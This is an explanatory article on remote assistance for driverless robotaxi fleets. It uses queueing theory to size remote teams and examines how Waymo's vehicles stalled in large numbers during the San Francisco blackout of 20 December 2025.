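# Mass stalls in driverless fleets: when too many vehicles need remote help at once

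## How remote help for driverless vehicles works, and what a mass stall is

A driverless fleet is a group of vehicles, most often taxis, that a company runs on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. Software on board each vehicle steers, brakes and picks the lane. The software handles nearly every situation, and a small team of people at computers, sometimes on another continent, helps with the rest. They usually answer requests from vehicles one at a time and do not watch the vehicles drive.

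The arrangement works because few vehicles need help at any one moment. Sometimes many need it at once and the team cannot help them all in time, so vehicles stand still in the street with passengers inside and traffic behind them.

Much of what the public knows about these teams comes from seven American companies' replies to questions that Senator Edward Markey sent them in February 2026. The companies were Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Aurora's remote staff can give a truck only information or advice, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The same published file contains the other six companies' replies. Outsiders have checked little of what the companies wrote, although Waymo hired the auditor TÜV SÜD to examine its programme in 2025.

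### One request from start to finish

An exception is a situation that an automated vehicle will not resolve without human help. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs about 3,000 robotaxis in six American cities, describes a typical case in *Fleet response* (2024). A vehicle approaches a construction site where cones are arranged in an odd pattern, and the software cannot determine which lane they close. The vehicle slows, may stop, and sends a request with the question "Which lane is closed?"

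Waymo's system passes the request to a free remote assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant sees live video from the outside cameras and a 3D drawing of what the software detects around the vehicle, and can rewind the video to see what led to the situation. Often the assistant only needs to mark a lane as closed or request a particular lane. In the hardest cases, the assistant proposes a path for the vehicle to follow. The software checks the answer against current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. Once the vehicle moves on, the assistant is free to take another request.

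All this usually takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter to Markey. The radio link accounts for very little of that time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to the company's American centres and 250 to those abroad. The rest is the time a person takes to look, think and click, plus any wait for someone to become free. That wait should be short on a quiet day, but it is the part that grows in a mass stall.

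The effect of a slow answer depends on what the vehicle does while it waits. Waymo says its software keeps working on the problem and resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Some requests come from vehicles that could confidently proceed anyway. Motional says that a vehicle that meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area first comes to a safe stop, then sends its question with a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or replaces it, for example with two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage. A late answer does not delay a vehicle that has kept moving, but a stopped vehicle remains an obstacle until the answer arrives. A company's total number of requests, even if it were public, would therefore not reliably show how many vehicles a slow queue would leave stopped.

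*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report Senator Edward J. Markey's office produced from the letters, records that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but these shares do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

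The companies also assured Markey that their software ignores dangerous advice. His office's report contrasts this with a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant supplied incorrect information. One case can't establish a failure rate, but it does show that the software won't catch every bad answer. This matters when remote assistants face a long queue and are tempted to answer faster.

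### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a remote operator answers a query from the vehicle or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself, whereas in remote driving the operator steers and brakes the vehicle directly.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless vehicles, makes much the same distinction. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of the rules the department adopted that April, uses "remote driver" only for someone who performs part or all of the driving in real time. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department aligned both definitions with the engineering standard SAE J3016 after the industry complained of a mismatch.

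Most of the seven companies say that their staff cannot drive a vehicle remotely. Tesla's staff can as a last resort, but they may take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may not drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can prompt a stopped vehicle to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. Waymo says that nobody has used the tool outside training.

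Remote assistance and remote driving differ in their staffing needs mostly because of the time they take. An assistant who answers a question in seconds can help many vehicles in an hour, while a remote driver has to stay with one vehicle until the manoeuvre is over. Remote driving can still help in a stall because it may move a vehicle when no answer from an assistant will.

### Riders, police and roadside crews

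When a vehicle stops, remote staff may have to deal with a frightened or impatient rider as well as the vehicle. At Tesla, the operators who help the cars also talk to riders over two-way audio, so a rider and a vehicle may need the same operator at once. Waymo gives its harder cases to an Event Response Team, senior staff based in the United States who deal with collisions, riders, police and tow trucks.

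Police and firefighters also need to be able to reach the operator, usually by telephone. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a robotaxi. He got into it after about 30 seconds, then spent nearly a minute in contact with Waymo to switch off the automated driving and take the car to a nearby garage. Waymo puts the whole episode at under three minutes, which is a good result for a single car when an officer is free to move it. California has since tightened its requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* dates the new emergency-response provisions from 1 July 2026. They require operators to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, according to the news aggregator Particle News' *California lets police cite AV manufacturers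 for driverless car violations*.

When remote help cannot move a vehicle, someone has to go there and drive or tow it away, which is called manual retrieval. Waymo calls its crews Roadside Assistance, and Motional sends field staff. Manual retrieval is the slowest form of help because the crew must first get through traffic, which a stalled fleet makes worse.

### Span, and why companies want it large

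Span is the number of vehicles per remote assistant on duty. Waymo treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but in the letter declining to give it, the company says that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of just over 3,000, which makes a span of about 43. This figure is rough because some of the vehicles are parked or charging at any moment, which makes the working span smaller, while the 70 agents include the Event Response Team, which leaves fewer people for ordinary questions.

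Companies want a large span because it lowers labour costs. If an assistant costs $40 an hour, remote help adds $40 to the hourly cost of running each vehicle at a span of 1, and $4 at a span of 10. In an invented fleet of 800 vehicles with 15 assistants on duty, the span is about 53, and remote help costs 75 cents per vehicle per hour at the same wage, which is also invented. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, notes that one remote operator per vehicle would save money over an ordinary driver only if the operators worked somewhere with lower wages. This explains the interest in Waymo's figure of 70. Human Progress' *Waymo reveals key stat*, quoting the newsletter Understanding AI, treats that figure as important to the company's commercial prospects.

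The saving per vehicle shrinks quickly as span rises. Doubling the invented fleet's span from 53 to 107 would save about 38 cents per vehicle-hour, much less than the company saved by going from 1 to 10. Across 800 vehicles running day and night, that still comes to about $2.6 million a year. But it would also double the number of vehicles that depend on each assistant when something goes wrong everywhere at once.

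Better software also pushes span up. Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen materially and that staffing will follow. That is reasonable on ordinary days. But the number of vehicles that would need help in a power cut depends on how many are on the street and how the software handles the outage, and the everyday request rate is a poor guide to either.

### When exceptions arrive together

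Companies can assign many vehicles to each remote operator because they expect that one vehicle's trouble will not make another's more likely, and that requests for help will be scattered randomly over the hour instead of bunching. Call centres make the same assumption about their callers, and Goodall uses a call-centre formula to estimate how many remote operators a fleet would need.

Remote help for driverless vehicles can be compared to lift repair. A firm can look after all the lifts in a city with a handful of engineers because lifts usually break down for unrelated reasons, such as a worn cable or a jammed door, and on most days only a few break. But a power cut stops every lift at once, some with people inside, and the firm has no more engineers than usual. Even an accurate count of ordinary breakdowns doesn't help the firm prepare for a cause that all the lifts share.

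Goodall estimates how many remote operators the United States would need if all driving were automated. He assumes that each vehicle needs help once every 397 hours of operation, the rate at which Waymo's test vehicles disengaged in California in 2018, and that each session lasts five minutes. Under these assumptions, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But about 147,000 vehicles are moving in Boston at an average moment, and if a lockdown left all of them in need of a remote driver, the national workforce could not cover that one city. Goodall's inputs are old, and disengagements are a crude proxy for requests for help. Better inputs would not solve the problem, though, because a lower request rate would reduce the workforce without reducing the number of vehicles that need help in a lockdown.

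Correlated exceptions arise together because the vehicles share a cause, such as a blackout, a lost connection or a flood. Even on a normal afternoon, one badly placed row of cones can cause exceptions for several vehicles in turn, and a team with a little spare capacity will handle them. A mass stall is the extreme case, in which many vehicles of one fleet stand still at the same time because of correlated exceptions. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes "a concentrated spike" of requests from its vehicles to confirm that they could cross. Answers fell behind, some vehicles added to the congestion while they waited, and the company paused its service.

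Zoox says it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if needed, will call in more of them, move sessions to another centre or cut the number of robotaxis available. Waymo says it can shift work between four centres if one fails. This protects a fleet well against the loss of a centre, but it helps much less when requests surge everywhere, because the other three centres are also overloaded.

A driverless vehicle that cannot continue normally makes a fallback stop by itself, in its lane or at the kerb. Regulators call the resulting state a "minimal risk condition", which the DMV's rules describe as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Several of the companies rely on this fallback when a vehicle loses its connection, so that it pulls over or at least halts safely. Because the definition concerns only the risk of a crash, a vehicle can meet it while blocking a lane. The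 California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that such stops sometimes happen in an active travel lane.

The same decision created the term "stoppage event" for when a vehicle has stopped and, for longer than a set time, cannot proceed without outside assistance. The Commission, which regulates paid passenger service in California, set that time at 30 seconds for monthly fleet totals and two minutes for reports on individual stops. From here on, "stoppage event" means the two-minute version, which is more useful for studying a stall because companies must report when and where the vehicle stood, what it blocked and how the stop ended.

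Remote assistance counts as outside assistance, and time is counted from when the vehicle stops, even if it stopped for a red light. The same question therefore leaves no individual record if the vehicle waits 20 seconds for an answer, but does if the vehicle waits in the queue for three minutes. The required fields don't link one vehicle's stop to another's, so a mass stall appears in the data only as a cluster of records close together in time and place.

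Anyone who plans remote support for a fleet, or has to judge a company's plan, starts by working out how many staff are needed on ordinary days. The next step is to list the problems that could affect many vehicles at once and calculate how each would affect the queue for help. The planner can then reduce the number of requests, add staff, rank the waiting vehicles, pause the fleet and send crews to clear the road, and has to prove that these measures work before a mass stall happens.

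## Sizing the remote team for an ordinary day

The number of remote assistants a fleet needs on an ordinary day depends on how often its vehicles ask for help and how long each request takes. Companies measure both, and Motional told Senator Markey that it judges its agents partly on how quickly they connect to a vehicle and resolve its request. But the seven companies that wrote to Markey keep their request rates secret, so the calculations below use the invented fleet of 800 vehicles and 15 assistants. All the vehicles are on the road, and on average each asks for help once an hour and each request takes an assistant 45 seconds.

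### Fan-out

Researchers who study people controlling several robots reached this problem first. They call the number of robots that one person can effectively control the fan-out, and theirs is a line of work that Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, cite as a relative of their own. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich set out the idea in 2003, and Jacob Crandall, Mary Cummings and others developed it later. The usual formula is:

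fan-out = (time a vehicle runs alone ÷ time it takes to help it) + 1

If a robot runs alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, its operator can help five others while it runs, which makes six robots in all. The 1 in the formula is the robot the operator is helping.

In the invented fleet, each vehicle spends 45 seconds of every hour getting help and the other 3,555 seconds running alone. The fan-out is 3,555 ÷ 45 + 1, or 80 vehicles per assistant, so ten assistants should be enough for 800 vehicles.

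A fan-out of 80 vehicles per assistant keeps every assistant busy every second, which works only if each request arrives just as the assistant finishes the last one. Independent requests don't meet that condition, because they sometimes overlap. When they do, one vehicle has to wait, and the assistant never has spare time to catch up. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on fan-out, and a real team should operate below it.

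Cummings and her colleague Paul Mitchell, who studied operators controlling several drones, dealt with part of this problem by counting waiting time. A vehicle may wait while the operator works out the situation or helps other vehicles, or because the operator has lost track and hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Adding the waiting time to the helping time reduces the fan-out. With an average wait of 15 seconds, the invented fleet's fan-out would be 3,555 ÷ 60 + 1, or about 60.

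Robotaxis mostly avoid the problem of unnoticed vehicles, since each one sends its own request, and the 45 seconds already include the time an assistant takes to understand the scene. The remaining delay is the wait while assistants help other vehicles, which depends on how many assistants there are. The planner therefore needs to know the wait to choose the number of assistants, but can't calculate the wait without that number. An average can also hide long waits. The average is 15 seconds if every vehicle waits that long, but also if one vehicle in 20 waits five minutes and the rest don't wait at all.

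### Offered load and random arrivals

The wait can be calculated with queueing theory, the mathematics that telephone companies developed to decide how many lines and operators they needed. The calculation starts from the offered load, which is the request rate multiplied by the average handling time. The invented fleet sends 800 requests an hour at 45 seconds each, which makes ten hours of work every hour, so an average of ten assistants are busy. Dividing the 800 vehicles by the fan-out of 80 also gives ten because it is the same calculation in another form.

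Queueing theory adds a description of how requests bunch. Requests are usually assumed to form a Poisson process, in which they come one at a time, at a steady average rate, and independently, so a request from one vehicle doesn't change the chance that another will ask for help in the next second. Independence is a fair assumption for 800 vehicles scattered over a city, each held up by a different double-parked van.

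Even independent requests bunch by chance. If the invented fleet had unlimited staff, requests in progress would average ten, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. So 13 at once would be common and 16 would happen now and then. The team has five assistants above the average of ten to absorb this variation.

### When every assistant is busy

The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out two formulas for requests that arrive when everyone is busy. In Erlang B the request is lost, like a telephone call that gets an engaged tone, while in Erlang C it waits in line.

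Both start from the same calculation. Let A be the offered load, N the number of assistants, and p(n) the share of time in which exactly n requests are in progress. Requests arrive at a rate λ, and each busy assistant finishes one every S seconds on average. Over a long period, the number in progress must rise from n − 1 to n as often as it falls back, so λ × p(n − 1) = (n ÷ S) × p(n). Substituting A = λ × S gives p(n) = (A ÷ n) × p(n − 1). Applying this repeatedly, starting from p(0), shows that p(n) is proportional to Aⁿ/n!.

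In Erlang B the number can't go above N, and the share of requests lost is the share of time in which all N assistants are busy:

B = (Aᴺ/N!) ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ/N!)

In Erlang C the number can go higher, but only N assistants are working, so above N each further step multiplies p by A ÷ N. Adding up those steps gives the share of requests that have to wait:

C = (N × B) ÷ (N − A × (1 − B))

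This is a shorter form of the formula Goodall uses, and it holds only when A is smaller than N. The average wait is C × S ÷ (N − A). If requests are served in order of arrival, the share that wait longer than t seconds is C × e^(−(N − A) × t ÷ S).

Both formulas depend on requests being independent in two ways. First, the request rate λ must be the same whether two vehicles or two hundred are already waiting. This is false in a blackout, when a long queue is a sign that the traffic lights are out and more vehicles are about to reach dark junctions. Second, the formulas treat the share of time when everyone is busy as the share of requests that arrive when everyone is busy. The two are equal for random arrivals, but clustered requests tend to arrive when the team is already occupied, so more of them wait than the formulas predict.

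For a stopped vehicle, Erlang C fits better because the vehicle stays in the street until somebody answers. But some requests, including most of Waymo's, are resolved by the vehicle before anyone answers, so they are neither lost nor kept waiting to the end. Counting them all in Erlang C would lead a planner to hire too many people, so the rate should include only requests that an assistant has to handle.

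Erlang B suits help that is useless if it comes late. Hickert and colleagues study such a case, in which automated cars join a motorway from a slip road and a remote supervisor takes over driving when a car and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within a few seconds. In their Theorem 1, cars arrive at several ramps as independent Poisson processes. They add these streams together, keep the share of cars that face a possible conflict, and apply Erlang B to find the fraction that no supervisor is free to help. The theorem also requires λ to be smaller than μ, the rate at which one supervisor finishes merges. That would limit the whole team to less work than one person could do, which can't be intended, since their examples include a team of 45. The formula doesn't need the condition, because lost requests never pile up.

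The main result is that the effect of adding automated cars depends on whether they cooperate. If they can't communicate, a larger share of them in traffic means more merges and a need for more supervisors. If cars already on the motorway share their planned paths and make room, the need falls overall as the share of automated cars grows. With automated cars at 30% of traffic, the same team covers 99.9999% of the merges that need supervision if the cars cooperate, against just over 90% if they don't. These are calculated figures that nobody has tested on a road. They are optimistic because the theorem assumes that a merging car's chance of meeting a conflict is the same at every ramp at all times. Real traffic gets heavier on many ramps at once, so requests rise together.

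### The invented fleet on a normal day

With a load of ten and 15 assistants, Erlang C gives short waits. About 10% of requests arrive when all assistants are busy, the average wait over all requests is about one second, and about 0.4% of requests, or roughly three an hour, wait longer than 30 seconds. A vehicle that stops to ask for help therefore stands still for about 46 seconds on average, including 45 seconds of handling.

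The table gives the same calculation for smaller teams in the invented fleet.

| Assistants on duty | Span | Requests that wait | Average wait | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 53 | 10% | 1 second | 0.4% |
| 13 | 62 | 29% | 4 seconds | 4% |
| 12 | 67 | 45% | 10 seconds | 12% |
| 11 | 73 | 68% | 31 seconds | 35% |

Cutting the team from 15 assistants to 13 saves money and adds little to riders' waits, but cutting it from 12 to 11 triples the average wait. With ten, the number calculated from fan-out, the formula no longer applies and the queue grows without limit.

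The invented fleet is also busier at some hours than its daily average. If requests run 30% above average on a wet Friday evening, the load is 13, and the same 15 assistants leave 50% of requests waiting, with an average wait of 11 seconds. A planner should size the team for the busiest ordinary hour, or vary the number on duty through the day. Waymo appears to do something like this. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told San Francisco's supervisors that the company analyses demand in detail and adjusts the supply of assistants, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

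Waits also depend on how much handling times vary. Erlang C assumes an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones. Hickert and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic at the short end, since helping a vehicle rarely takes almost no time. For a robotaxi fleet, the long end is the bigger worry, because one assistant may spend ten minutes with a police officer or a frightened rider. Suppose most requests in the invented fleet take 20 seconds and about one in 23 takes ten minutes. The average is still 45 seconds, but a standard correction for the greater spread makes the average wait roughly four times as long. That is still under four seconds, so on an ordinary day the team can handle quite a lot of variation in request length.

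On these assumptions, Erlang C gives about one wait of more than two minutes among the roughly seven million requests the invented fleet sends each year. A wait that long is enough by itself to make a stoppage event. If a real fleet of this kind had a hundred such waits in one evening, bad luck would be a very poor explanation, and the planner should conclude that requests had stopped arriving independently.

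### Why large teams look efficient

The 15 assistants cope in large part because they share one queue. Suppose the company instead divided the invented fleet into five districts, each with 160 vehicles and three assistants who help nobody else. With the same number of staff and the same work per person, 44% of requests would wait, the average wait would be 20 seconds, and 23% of requests would wait longer than 30 seconds. Three assistants in one district may be idle while vehicles queue in another.

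The advantage grows with fleet size. If the invented fleet grew to 8,000 vehicles, its load would be 100, and about 115 assistants would keep the share of requests that wait near 10%. The fleet would have ten times the vehicles but need less than eight times the staff, so the span would rise from 53 to 70 vehicles per assistant. Random peaks partly cancel out in a larger fleet, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the load. It is about 32% of a load of 10 but 10% of a load of 100, so a big team needs proportionally fewer spare people.

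Goodall's national estimate is an extreme case. He estimates that about 12 million vehicles are on American roads at any moment, which on his assumptions gives an offered load of about 2,500. By the same reasoning, about 70 spare assistants, or 3%, would keep nine in ten requests from waiting. His total of 19,072 operators is much larger mainly because it covers every shift.

Pooling works only if vehicles need help independently, because peaks cancel out only when they come at different times. If a common cause raises requests by 20%, the load on the hypothetical fleet of 800 vehicles rises from 10 to 12, which its 15 assistants can still handle, though more slowly. In the fleet of 8,000, the load rises from 100 to 120, and its 115 assistants can't keep up. The larger team gives better service on ordinary days but has less protection against a shared problem, and its daily statistics would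 not show this weakness.

### Remote driving needs far more people

All the spans so far assume help that takes seconds, but remote driving can last the whole journey. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) calculated the effect on staffing in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*. They simulated driverless Dutch lorries, using freight schedules for the province of South Holland, and assigned 1% of an average day's tours (about 1,240) to remote drivers. When a lorry is ready to leave, it gets a remote driver or, if none is free, joins a first-come, first-served queue. The driver takes up to three minutes to take over, drives the trip, and can then drive another lorry while the first one loads or unloads. Nobody drives for more than four and a half hours without a rest.

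Madadi and colleagues simulated 360 combinations of start time, shift length, takeover time and number of drivers per lorry. At most 0.6 remote drivers per lorry were needed to avoid delay, which is a span of about 1.7 lorries per driver and a labour saving of at least 40%. With 0.5 drivers per lorry and a nine-hour shift, the average wait was 4 to 10 minutes and more than 90% of tours still finished on time. With 0.3, in the hardest case, lorries that joined the queue waited 85 minutes on average. Running the centre for 24 hours spread the work out, and 250 drivers then handled 800 lorries with average waits of 4 to 12 minutes. These simulated lorries are unrelated to the invented fleet of 800 robotaxis.

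Fan-out gives nearly the same answer. The average tour lasts 7.4 hours, of which 3.7 are driving, so a lorry needs a remote driver for about half the tour and stands at the dock for the rest. The fan-out is therefore two lorries per driver, or 0.5 drivers per lorry, which is close to the point where delays appear in the simulation. One driver can cover two lorries because of the loading time, and a robotaxi that needs a remote driver in the middle of the road has no loading time.

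In the simulation, requests follow departure times rather than a Poisson process. Departures cluster because businesses keep similar hours, and the ratio that avoids delay changes with when the centre opens. The simulation therefore includes one cause that the lorries share, the working day, but no road closure or network failure that stops them all. Its figure of 0.6, like Erlang's, is for ordinary days.

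### What companies have disclosed

Waymo's February 2026 statement makes clear that its 70 remote assistants are the number on duty, not the total employed. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports the company's answer to Markey in the same terms. Other reports differ. KQED reported in March 2026 that the company "currently employs 70 remote operators", while The Voice of San Francisco, covering the same hearing, described a group of about 70 in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, which could mean either the total or a single shift.

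The difference is large because somebody has to fill each seat day and night. Interiano says Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating four-day and three-day weeks. They average 42 of the week's 168 hours, so each seat needs four people. On a similar roster, 70 agents on duty would mean about 280 on the payroll. If 70 were the whole payroll, only 17 or 18 would be on duty, and the span would be about 170 instead of 43. Breaks widen the gap a little further. May Mobility's assistants get 80 minutes of breaks in an eight-and-a-quarter-hour day, so they are at their desks about 84% of the time. The invented fleet would need about 18 assistants at work to keep 15 answering.

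The number of vehicles per agent depends on which vehicles are counted. Waymo says its fleet drives more than four million miles a week. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 of its 3,000 vehicles are moving at an average moment, or about 23 per agent. Counting the whole fleet gives about 43 per agent. Comparisons between companies need to use the same count for each.

Older figures come from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed its robotaxi business. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time, and the company said it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. At that rate of assistance, the fan-out, or the most cars one assistant could handle, is 25 to 50, so Cruise assigned fewer cars to each assistant than the maximum. Together, the two figures imply that assistants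 were busy between 30% and 80% of the time.

None of the companies operating in 2026 has published both a staffing ratio and a request rate. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro gave Markey no staffing ratio, and May Mobility said only that it employs "a relatively small number" of assistants. Waymo gives a ratio without a request rate, but its other figures set an upper limit on the work per ride. Seventy agents on duty all week supply 11,760 hours, which spread over more than 400,000 rides per week is at most about 106 seconds of an agent's time per ride, including the Event Response Team's. The time agents actually spend on requests must be lower, or the queue would never clear, but it could be 80 seconds or 10, so Waymo's published figures don't show whether the team is near its limit or mostly idle.

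## San Francisco, 20 December 2025: a blackout fills the queue

On at least one evening, requests reached Waymo's assistants faster than they could answer them. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas, and some of the company's robotaxis stopped at junctions where the traffic signals had gone dark. The California Public Utilities Commission asked how many had stopped, for how long and why. Waymo's reply (2026), filed on 30 January, gives most of the known times and totals. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, responded two weeks later, also on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) includes the city's records of emergency calls and dispatches, and doesn't always match Waymo's account.

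### The day by the clock

The first outage began at about 9:40 AM, according to CBS News' *Major outage leaves more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power*. Waymo's account starts at noon, when some signals were already dark. The main failure came at 1:09 PM and peaked two hours later with about 130,000 customers affected, according to PG&E (2025), the utility that supplies the city. (Consultants later blamed moisture and dirt on the equipment, according to Rodríguez (2026), *New report shows what caused San Francisco's blackout in December*.) Waymo says that during these first hours its cars had no "notable issues" with dark signals and kept carrying passengers.

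At about 3 PM Waymo began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power, not because of conditions on the streets. The company gives this reason only in a footnote and doesn't say how many cars came back. An hour later its press office told the San Francisco Chronicle that Waymos were still serving the city, according to the Chronicle article that Mass Transit republished as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

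At about 5 PM, requests for remote help rose well above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. At 5:46 PM, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or bring them back. The public learned of the suspension a little after 7 PM, when a company spokesperson wrote to Mission Local (2025).

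Suspending the service stopped new trips but left cars on the street. Waymo's protocol is to take riders to their destinations, so trips already under way continued, and cars heading for the depot had to get through the same jams as other traffic. The city received the most reports of stuck robotaxis between 6 and 8 PM, after the suspension. At 8:24 PM Mawakana told the mayor that every car had pulled over or was returning to base. Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

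### Why the cars waited

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California drivers are supposed to, by stopping and then going in turn. The software can do this without help, but in some cases (Waymo's example is a blackout) the car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to cross. It waits there until somebody answers. Waymo designed it this way to keep a car from entering a junction when it shouldn't because the software is uncertain, and on most days the answer comes quickly.

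Waymo's software resolves most requests before anyone replies, but a confirmation request stays in the queue until an assistant reaches it. If these requests keep arriving faster than assistants can clear them, the team reaches saturation, meaning every assistant is busy and the queue keeps growing.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation check in its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and that the check worked during smaller outages. This is plausible, because when one junction loses power, only a few cars request confirmation and an assistant spends a few seconds on each. On 20 December, 829 Waymo vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, an average of more than eight each, so a car that had just received an answer could reach another dark signal a few streets later and send a new request. With hundreds of cars on the road and much of the city dark, Waymo needed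 either far fewer checks or far more assistants.

Waiting cars also obstruct other traffic. Tyler Cervini, a resident of the Mission District, told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his flat and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected the worst trouble at the busiest junctions, since drivers can go round one stalled car but not easily round several. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) reported in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, for The San Francisco Standard, that many of the complaints to 311, the city's non-emergency line, did concern the busy Fell, Oak and Market Streets.

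Some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a remote-assistance system that treats each car separately. Even if an assistant correctly answers a request from the second car in a line, that car can't move until someone helps the one in front.

### What the figures count

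Waymo has published four main figures about the day, all from its own records.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 829 vehicles | Waymo vehicles that spent any time in the affected area between noon and 11 PM | How many were there at once |
| More than 7,000 dark signals | Successful crossings that Saturday | How many crossings needed a request, and how long the cars waited |
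| 1,593 stoppage events | Stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, between noon and 11 PM, in which the car could not proceed without outside help | Where and when the cars stopped, and for how long |
| Over 96% | The share of those stoppage events that ended with the car driving on by itself | How long the car had stood there first |

The third figure, 1,593, counts stops, so a car that stopped three times counts three times. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote in its summary of a March hearing that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at darkened intersections or in traffic lanes". That can't be right, because Waymo had only about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, and 829 of them entered the affected area. Since at most 829 cars could have stopped, at least 764 of the stops were repeats. A Waymo spokesperson made the same point to The Voice of San Francisco.

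The most important number for a mass stall is how many cars stood still at the same moment, which neither 1,593 nor 829 measures. It equals the rate at which stops begin multiplied by their average length, the same calculation that gives offered load. Suppose all 1,593 stops began between 5 and 8 PM. If they lasted five minutes on average, about 44 cars were standing still at a typical moment in that period. If they lasted 20 minutes, about 177 were. Spreading the stops evenly from noon to 11 PM gives 12 and 48 instead. These durations are guesses, and the highest estimate is about fifteen times the lowest, so the published total is of rather little use for judging how badly the fleet blocked the city at its worst.

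Waymo argues that the total also overstates its effect on traffic, because some stops had nothing to do with crossing a dark junction. It says the count may include cars held up by other people's erratic driving, congestion from the outage, or ordinary causes such as a crowded merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. The company adds that only an expert reviewing each stop could be certain that the car had needed help. This argument has some merit, since a car in a gridlocked street can easily stand for two minutes.

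Congestion from the blackout is still an effect of the blackout, so removing the stops that congestion caused would give a worse estimate of how many cars the blackout stopped, though a better one of the harm done by the confirmation check. The company hasn't published the count for an ordinary Saturday, which would show how many of the 1,593 were routine. The city's much cruder comparison suggests that the day was far from routine. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 PM and midnight on 20 December, compared with six on the Saturday before. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one vehicle, and many of the reports mention traffic lights. A blackout makes people more likely to complain, which would inflate the increase, but SFMTA thinks its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down.

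The 96% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it doesn't measure how long the stops lasted. Few stops needed manual retrieval, and some of the 60 or so cars that crews did retrieve had parked out of the way of traffic. But the 96% would include a car that stood in a junction for 40 minutes before driving off, as well as one that left after two minutes and five seconds. At least some of the blockages were long, since one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. All seven transit incidents in SFMTA's count involved stuck Waymos blocking the way.

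### Why five o'clock?

The surge in requests came five hours after Waymo noticed the first dark signals. Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, explained the gap to the city's supervisors in March. Early on, he said, the cars treated dark junctions as four-way stops. As the outage continued into the evening, its scale, together with the software's caution at fully dark signals, became a "unique challenge". More cars met dark junctions, more of them asked for confirmation, and the answers slowed down.

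The delay is shorter on PG&E's timeline, in which the main outage began at 1:09 PM, about four hours before the surge, and peaked about two hours before it. Waymo's explanation still has a problem. By 3:30 PM PG&E had stabilised the grid and expected no more customers to lose power, so the blackout was probably no larger at 5 PM than at 3 PM. A long outage would explain a growing backlog if requests had been arriving all afternoon slightly faster than Waymo could handle them. But Waymo says the number of requests jumped at about 5 PM, and an outage that has stopped spreading doesn't cause a jump just by continuing.

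City officials also dispute that the first hours were quiet. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the Department of Emergency Management, told the supervisors that problems with driverless cars started "almost immediately". The first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 PM, found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it so other units could get in. The first 311 complaint about a stalled Waymo, at an intersection where the traffic signal was out, came at about 2:30 PM. Dispatchers began calling Waymo's emergency line at about 3 PM. These early cases are few, and nobody has established why the car at the substation stopped. They are consistent with scattered cars getting stuck all afternoon and the queue for remote help becoming overloaded at about 5 PM. That roughly matches Waymo's account, except for its claim that nothing notable happened before then.

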